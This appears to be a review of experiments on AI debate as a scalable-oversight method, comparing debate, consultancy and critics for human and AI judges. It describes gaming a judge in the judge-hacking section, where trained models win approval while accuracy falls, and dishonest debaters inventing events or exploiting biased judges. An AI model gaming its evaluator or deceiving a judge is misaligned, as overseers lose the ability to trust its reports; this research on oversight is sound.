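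They then tested whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more or less accurate. Twenty AI debaters of varying strength played a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when it argued for the right answer. When two copies of the same debater argued, the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. People also judged less accurately when they read debates between two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

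In that tournament, debaters were equally free to be persuasive on either side of a question. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested 369 people on AI-written debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric on one side moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

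The AI judges were biased toward longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes accepted quotes that the program had marked as unverified. They were also overconfident, whereas people tended to be underconfident after a debate. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between the scores of a judge with no information about the story and one that could read it.

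### What the information gap contributed

The judge could not see the story, so the debaters could help by quoting passages and by arguing about them. Khan and colleagues tested these separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The judge became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent events. It was much more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

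This matches what Parrish and colleagues found in 2022, when snippets helped people but adding arguments did not. When Khan and colleagues surveyed the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

An opponent therefore seems to help mainly by finding passages in the text that the other side leaves out. This is valuable because dishonest consultants did most of their damage by omission. But Irving and colleagues hoped for more in 2018, when they proposed that debate could guide a judge through reasoning too difficult for the judge to do alone. In these experiments, the judge could have answered the question by reading the story.

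It also limits the results to questions with a source the judge trusts. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could make up a whole alternative story in which its answer is right.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People have prior opinions about public controversies, unlike the plots of obscure science fiction stories, and may simply side with the debater who agrees with them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They selected 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and cited sources the researchers gave it.

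Mainstream views were little help on specific claims. Someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Before reading anything, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these results:

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
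|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and only 4.7 among sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though this difference in consultancy's effect is also uncertain (p = 0.13).

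A lone consultant could easily mislead mainstream judges. When the judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Overall, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did, but still not accurate enough to be of much use. The Brier score, the average squared error of their stated confidence, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

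### Debates without a source to quote

In all the experiments described so far, the debaters had documents to draw on. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued only from what they already knew, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debates covered ten technical topics, such as quantum computers, planets around other stars and 3D-printed organs. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Each of the 507 participants took part in one session, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that nobody has built a working quantum computer.

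One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. The debater with the true statement cited a 1973 ban and Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Its opponent replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account was more believable.

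One group read a debate and answered again. Two more groups did the same and then discussed the question, either with other people or with two AI models. The table shows their answers before any discussion, with a fourth group that had a consultancy instead:

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 people | 16 people |
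| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 people | 19 people |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 people | 21 people |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 people | 18 people |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. Accuracy rose 16 points in the debate-only group, a significant gain after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), while the change after consultancy was not significant. But these separate tests do not compare debate with consultancy, and the two groups started ten points apart. A simple test on the published counts gives p ≈ 0.24 for the difference in final accuracy (57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy) and p ≈ 0.03, before any correction, for the difference in how much accuracy changed.

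The debate-only group's low starting point also makes its gain look larger, because people who guess twice tend to score closer to 50% the second time. Guessing again cannot explain the whole gain, though. It would have produced about 14 corrections for every 10 losses, and the group had 19 corrections and 4 losses. Still, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin flip for a group of this size.

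Combining the three debate groups gives a fairer estimate, since all three had answered before talking to anyone. The accuracy of these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of ten points from a start close to chance is good evidence that reading a debate helped. Debate's lead over consultancy is still uncertain (p ≈ 0.10 for the difference in changes), mainly because only 80 people were given a consultancy.

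Debate's main advantage over consultancy, which uses a lone adviser, was that it led far fewer people to abandon a right answer. Of the people who started with the right answer, 16% gave it up after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes, since 35% of the people who started with the wrong answer corrected it after a debate and 41% did so after a consultancy. Mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment showed a similar pattern.

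Consultancy also left people overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. In the debate-only group, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Among participants in that group who had a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate.

A fifth group of 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% after. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

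The researchers wrote all the statements themselves, and no topic experts checked them. They also required the debater defending the false statement to stick to the false general belief, however implausible. A debater free to choose a subtler falsehood might have been harder to beat.

### Voting and talking it over

Several judges can read the same debate and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect from their existing data by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028), but the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than a plain majority.

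Voting improved accuracy about as much as it would if the judges erred independently. In that case, three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict 62.8% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were more accurate individually, and combining up to six confidence-weighted verdicts raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

After debates, judges were right more often when they were confident, which must be true for weighting verdicts by confidence to help. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who read a finished debate and were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. On the technical topics used by Carro and colleagues, verdicts given with that much confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

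Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Groups of two to four people chatted online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who talked with two AI models, one defending each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

### AI judges on the same questions

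Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models hardly changed or improved slightly. The small open model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so its answers depended mostly on the order.

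The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers used the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) to give each judge a true or false general belief. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The prompt told the judges to stay in character but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these figures partly measure how each model balanced the two instructions.

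In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges seemed to do better when given a person's background and beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human participants, and it was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the profile. Without a profile, it was right after 69.8%, about the same as people.

Carro and colleagues then formed panels from the judges with instilled beliefs. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell by five points when the judges had to agree. Voting produced a small gain that was not significant. In panels of seven copies that discussed the debate without having to agree, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was also not a significant change. Discussion helped only in panels of seven drawn from different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006).

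The difference appears in how outnumbered judges behaved. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic profile, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of profiles caused the difference.

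## When a weaker AI judge gains from hearing an opponent

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people can give, so AI judges would have to give most of them. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same debates, and the effects ranged from a modest gain to a loss. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the judge lacks and on whether the opponent is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

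### With and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test in 2024. They took nine sets of questions, reduced each question to two possible answers, and sampled 128 per set. Three sets had an information gap, because the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five had no hidden material and covered subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate science. The ninth combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

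Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering, where the judge hears no arguments, is a tougher comparison. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself, so if a judge lacks only a document, giving it that document works best.

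On text questions without an article, whether debate helped depended on the judge. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged copies of itself, were less accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate (p = 0.037), and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from.

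Using more persuasive debaters also helped less than it had in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. It made the judge somewhat more accurate when there was a hidden article, but made little difference otherwise.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this information. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in its own favour.

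Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no significant difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. If so, some training as a judge might help.

### Letting the model choose its answer

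Kenton and colleagues then looked at open choice, using the sessions in which a debater or consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

A judge that heard only a consultant tended to accept the consultant's answer whether or not it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected more right ones.

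This trade can easily lower overall accuracy. If a model is right 84% of the time, it gives about five right answers for every wrong one, so losing one point of accuracy on the right answers cancels a five-point gain on the wrong ones. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant that chose its own answer than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with the consultant. The trade may still be worth making in training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

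The opponent in these debates had to object even when the first model was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting each model choose which answer to defend, even if both chose the same one.

### When both models are wrong

Elasky and Nakasako gave models this freedom in experiments published in February 2026. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The models wrote Python functions, which tests then checked, and solved ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. In some debates, two models each proposed and defended a solution, while in others one model proposed a solution and a critic responded. The judge could rule that both models were right or that both were wrong.

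One study compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which differed in the task, the models, the number of proposers and whether speakers picked the best of four drafts of each speech. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. Judges who saw only the proposed answers did as well or better in nearly every condition. The judge benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer but not from hearing the models argue about it.

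The worst result came from coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers. The false positive rate was 30% when the judge saw only the answers, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both proposers were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Two-proposer debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the answers, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Two consultants' speeches changed only 4.6%.

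Most debate experiments cannot detect this problem because the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is always right. Outside experiments, both models can easily be wrong.

But some of these errors may have come from flaws in the benchmark. Elasky and colleagues later ran an automated review of all 1,140 coding tasks and found problems in 646, such as ambiguous instructions and tests that fail correct programs. One task was to produce a series as long as the number of days in a date range, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January the correct length is ten, but the test required nine. Both debaters' programs produced ten, the judge accepted both, and the experiment counted this as a false positive.

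Elasky and colleagues now blame such faults for the 90% figure. This is plausible, because when two capable models both fail a task, there is a good chance that the test is wrong. If it is, the debate would have persuaded the judge of the truth. But it is unclear how much these faults explain. The February report describes its coding tasks as a cleaned version of the benchmark, while the later paper attributes the 90% to the original version. Debate also did badly on ARC-AGI, where the right answer is a single exact grid. With one GPT-5-mini proposer, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

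Only one condition favoured debate. It used the same puzzles and models, but speakers picked the best of four drafts. Accuracy rose to 80.1% after debate and fell to 75.0% after consultancy, so better debaters may help on hard tasks. On the coding tasks with one proposer, however, picking the best draft helped consultancy slightly more than debate.

### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues dropped the two-proposer format for their second study because they realised that two proposers have no reason to engage with each other if the judge scores each only on its own answer. In the new format, one model proposed an answer, and a copy of it acted as critic and decided whether to agree. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge ruled on the answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself, so the comparison did not put consultancy at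 a disadvantage by making the consultant lie.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added over 700 hard mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's gain in accuracy from debate over consultancy, in percentage points, followed by macro-F1 for four conditions. In the "critique" condition, the judge saw the answer and the critic's first assessment but none of the later speeches.

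| Task | Debater and judge | Accuracy gain (95% interval) | Answer only | Consultancy | Critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
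| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

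Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. But on mathematics, all three judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw only the answer, which makes debate look better by comparison. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and the answer alone scored 0.750, so debate only undid the harm from the proposer's defence. Debate beat the answer alone by more than about one point in only four rows.

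Where debate helped on code and logic, judges mostly improved by accepting fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report a drop of 7 to 10 points in false positives, but they count these as a share of all verdicts. As a share of wrong answers, the drop works out much larger, from roughly 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair on code, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Opus. Even so, a judge that accepts a third of wrong programs is not a reliable supervisor.

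One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or to report that this is impossible. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if it was below n. But the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. With three nodes, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.

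Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement, tried one trivial case and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried n = 3 and s = 3, an input neither model had tested. The program wrongly reported that it had found a tree, so the judge rejected it.

### How much the judge borrows from the critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong. Being better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough, since the debaters in all five pairs had that ability on code and logic, and two of the pairs still gained nothing.

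The paper's error counts give the following accuracies for those five pairs:

| Task and judge | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 75.8% | 90.8% |
| Logic, Opus 4.5 | 78.1% | 63.0% | 80.0% |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 89.4% | 78.3% | 88.7% |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 79.8% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 76.4% | 74.9% | 77.4% |

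Once the judge has read the critique, it is about as accurate as the critic. Its accuracy therefore improves a lot if the critic was much more accurate to begin with, and otherwise not at all. Using the critic's verdict alone would give almost the same result. The reason to have a judge is that the critic might be dishonest or badly wrong.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and look for checks that the judge did itself, such as tracing the program on a new input. The three judges that gained from debate made such checks in at least 91% of the verdicts they gave after hearing a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

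The dispute over "Blocked Points" is an example. In its last speech, the critic pointed out that the program fails for n = 0, where the right answer is 1 and the program prints 4. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in its table of checks that the program has a special case for n = 0 and prints 1. The program has no such special case.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. No person verified Claude Opus's reviews. The two conditions also held or failed together in all five pairs, since the judges that stopped checking were the ones whose critics had little or nothing to teach them. The pairs therefore cannot show whether checking matters by itself.

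Checking did not protect judges well against a mistaken critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because the critic made more of its mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though they prompted it to verify everything. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

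### One critique was enough

Later speeches made almost no difference. For the three pairs that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without those speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejecting the answer to accepting it and 28 from accepting to rejecting, but accuracy stayed about the same. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one.

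In debate theory, several rounds are useful because they narrow a big dispute to a claim the judge can check. A critic who can immediately name an input on which a program fails has already given the judge such a claim, so judges on these tasks may not have needed a longer debate. Rebuttals could still be useful on longer arguments or in training, which these experiments did not test.

A stronger judge also gained less from hearing an opponent. Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and had it judge the existing transcripts of the programming problems. The macro-F1 score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate. Debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors without help. The critic's own score works out to about 0.86, slightly above the stronger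 judge's score after debate.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the program independently, which seems to have led the smaller judge to invent bugs. It rejected one correct program on the grounds that a list index of −1 would overwrite the last item, although the line above ruled out that case. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose to 0.774 and debate's lead fell to 7 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this smaller lead the more reliable estimate. But the simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B worse, so there is no general rule about which instructions are best.

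### Why the two studies disagree

The debate format probably explains some of the difference between the February results and the later ones. Two proposers who defend their own answers may never tell the judge that both answers are wrong, whereas a critic can reject an answer without having a better one. But the February study also included debates with one proposer and a critic, and its totals suggest that debate did worse than consultancy in most of those conditions too.

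The judge's strength is another likely cause. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies and showed no clear gain from debate in either. Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-35B, all more capable models, gained the most in the second study. Together with the results from 2024, this suggests that debate helps judges that are strong enough to follow a critique but not strong enough to find the error themselves.

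The tasks changed as well. GPT-5-mini's two proposers both solved 82% of the February coding tasks, which left few errors for a debate to expose, and some of the apparent errors were faults in the tests. For the second study, Elasky and colleagues replaced that benchmark with harder tasks that had more reliable answers. They did not vary these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

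The models in both studies chose their own positions, unlike those in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where one side always had to object. Freedom to agree therefore does not explain the difference between the two studies.

### Is a free critic still debate?

When Elasky and colleagues published their results, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. The score depends partly on how often the judge says "right", and consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer. Debate could therefore score higher without giving the judge any useful information.

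In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how much of the difference this effect could explain. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge answered "right" 79% of the time after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point. The actual difference was 14 points.

They also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, however often the judge accepts an answer. In the five rows of the first table where debate significantly beat consultancy, balanced accuracy rose by 5.8 to 14.3 points, with the largest gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. Ordinary accuracy improved in the same five rows. These results answer the first objection, although ordinary accuracy often rose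 less than macro-F1.

Michael's second objection was that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra steps. He argued that researchers need to test models that compete if the work is to serve scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They call their format non-adversarial and say they want to train models in both this game and a zero-sum one.

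In one proposed reward scheme for the non-adversarial game, one model gains and the other loses if the proposer and critic disagree. If they agree, neither gets a reward, and both lose if they are wrong. This gives the critic a reason to object to wrong answers. But if the penalty depends on the judge's verdict, two models that agree on a wrong answer lose only when the judge spots the error without their help.

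### Opposition or a second opinion

The gains in the second study support getting an independent second opinion, rather than opposition as such. Whether the critic objects is informative in itself. Of every 1,000 programs by Qwen3.5-122B, about 264 were wrong. The critic objected to 192 of those and to 35 of the correct ones. Before hearing from the critic, the judge should put the chance of an error at 26%. Without considering the critic's reasons, the judge should raise this to 85% if the critic objects and lower it to 9% if the critic agrees. If an opponent had to object to every program, the judge could learn only from its arguments.

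A critic's agreement can be just as useful. Opus 4.5 rejected about 35% of the correct answers to the logic puzzles when it saw only the answers, but only about 1% after reading the critique. Its main improvement in this condition came from a critic confirming that the proposer was right.

The judge benefits only if a second model examines the same answer. Elasky and colleagues also tried two consultants, each of which gave and defended its own answer without seeing the other's, so the judge had more to read but neither answer was checked. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 score was 2.1 points higher than with one consultant (95% interval −1.5 to 5.6), and Qwen3-4B's was 5.6 points lower.

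Developers could measure the critic's advantage before relying on it, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, by testing the critic and the judge on questions with known answers. This works for programs and puzzles. For research plans and other work that is hard to grade, such questions may not exist, and a critic that is better at finding bugs is not necessarily better at judging experiments.

The calculation for the 1,000 programs also assumes that the critic gives its actual assessment. The critic in these experiments was a copy of the proposer, so if the proposer had an incentive to deceive the judge, the critic might have the same incentive to agree. An opponent that gains only by winning would have an incentive to expose the deception. This is the original argument for making debate a zero-sum game. Neither study by Elasky and colleagues trained a model to deceive, or compared a critic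 free to agree with an opponent required to disagree on the same questions. For models that make honest mistakes, a critic free to agree looks like the better choice.

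## What training models to win debates does to their answers

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way to assign rewards but, like most researchers, didn't train any models with it. Supporters of debate still expect its main benefit to come from training. They argue that any model trained to please a judge will find the judge's blind spots, and that an opponent trained alongside it will learn to point them out. Sceptics expect training to reward whatever persuades the judge, making both models more convincing but no more truthful.

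### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score a maths answer or test a piece of code. Most other work needs a judge, and because people cannot read millions of attempts, the judge is often another AI model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task any better, and it is called judge hacking when the score comes from a judge.

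*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how this happens without an opponent. Wang trained two small models on school word problems and rewarded them when a judge model, which stayed fixed during training, marked their answers correct. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. One model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, which was almost five times its size, accepted the answer.

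With a weaker judge, the smaller model's approval rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the strongest judge, accuracy stayed level, but by late in training even this judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, up from about a fifth at the start. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for matching the true answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it was able to improve. The smaller model made no clear gain with that reward.

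Testing the judge before training would not have revealed the full problem. Suppose a model uses an especially convincing trick in 1% of its answers and answers normally otherwise. The trick hardly affects the judge's measured accuracy. But if each training step raises the odds of the trick by 5%, the model uses it more than half the time after 100 steps and more than 99% of the time after 200. Answer-time experiments test judges on the arguments that models make before they are trained to win debates, and training changes those arguments.

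### The first gains from self-play

A 2023 attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to report a significant gain, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used questions about stories that the judge could not see, and assigned each debater an answer to defend in two speeches.

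The debater, a version of Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training made the debater more likely to produce the version that had worked better, as measured by the judge's confidence at the end. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

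Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training never used the right answers. The same kind of training raised the share of verdicts in consultants' favour from 36% to 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotes in the consultant's second speech repeated ones from its first. The debater's new skills also worked on a judge it had not trained against. Across the saved versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultant was 0.51, apparently because it had learned what convinced one particular judge.

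Rebuttals did not seem to explain debate's advantage. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Debates with one speech per side worked just as well as those with two. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having both sides present during training discourages tactics such as repetition, because they look weak next to evidence.

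### Selecting from many drafts

Arnesen's group assigned the answers, so training could only change how well the model argued for them. In later work, the proposer chooses its own answers, and researchers measure whether training makes them more accurate.

Training can improve a model's answers even if the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose a proposer is right 70% of the time, and a harsh critic persuades the judge to accept only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is then correct 41% of the time, worse than a coin flip. But a right answer is still twice as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training still favours right answers.

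Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N drafts, is a simpler stand-in for training. Khan and colleagues used it to make debaters more persuasive, and *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, extended it to both sides of a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every exchange.

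The proposer's selection favours answers that the judge approves of, and the critic's favours critiques that lower the judge's approval. If a model draws ten times at random, with replacement, from a pool of 50 drafts and keeps the best, the probability that it keeps the draft ranked r from the bottom is (r/50)¹⁰ − ((r − 1)/50)¹⁰. The top draft has an 18% chance of being kept, compared with 2% for a single draw. Researchers can therefore vary the selection pressure on either side by changing the number of draws, without generating new drafts.

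Without a critic, selecting the answers the judge preferred lowered accuracy on programming tasks but raised it by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Adding a critic stopped the decline on programming tasks. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think explained the gains on proofs, but not those on programs and puzzles.

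In one study, a critic told to attack every answer worked about as well, on average, as one whose strongest critiques the researchers had selected to win. In a follow-up, extra critiques helped much more when the judge's scores were averaged over many of them than when the critic used them to find its most damaging attack. These results count against the idea that the critic needs to compete, but the study's main analysis covered only 28 questions and could not rule out small effects.

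One of its examples shows what selection can favour. The task is to find the expected number of steps for a random walk to visit every point of a star with N arms, each M points long, starting from the centre. The proposer's program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives the right answer of 20 for the sample case of N = 2 and M = 2. One critique gave the answer for N = 2 and M = 1 as 6, matching the formula, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. Another critique gave the answer for the same case as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero.

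The second critique, which Arcadia presents as a successful counterexample, exposes a wrong program but also gets the answer wrong. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first end point, one step back, and then three more steps on average to reach the other end. A selection process that looks only at the verdict does not favor critiques with correct calculations.

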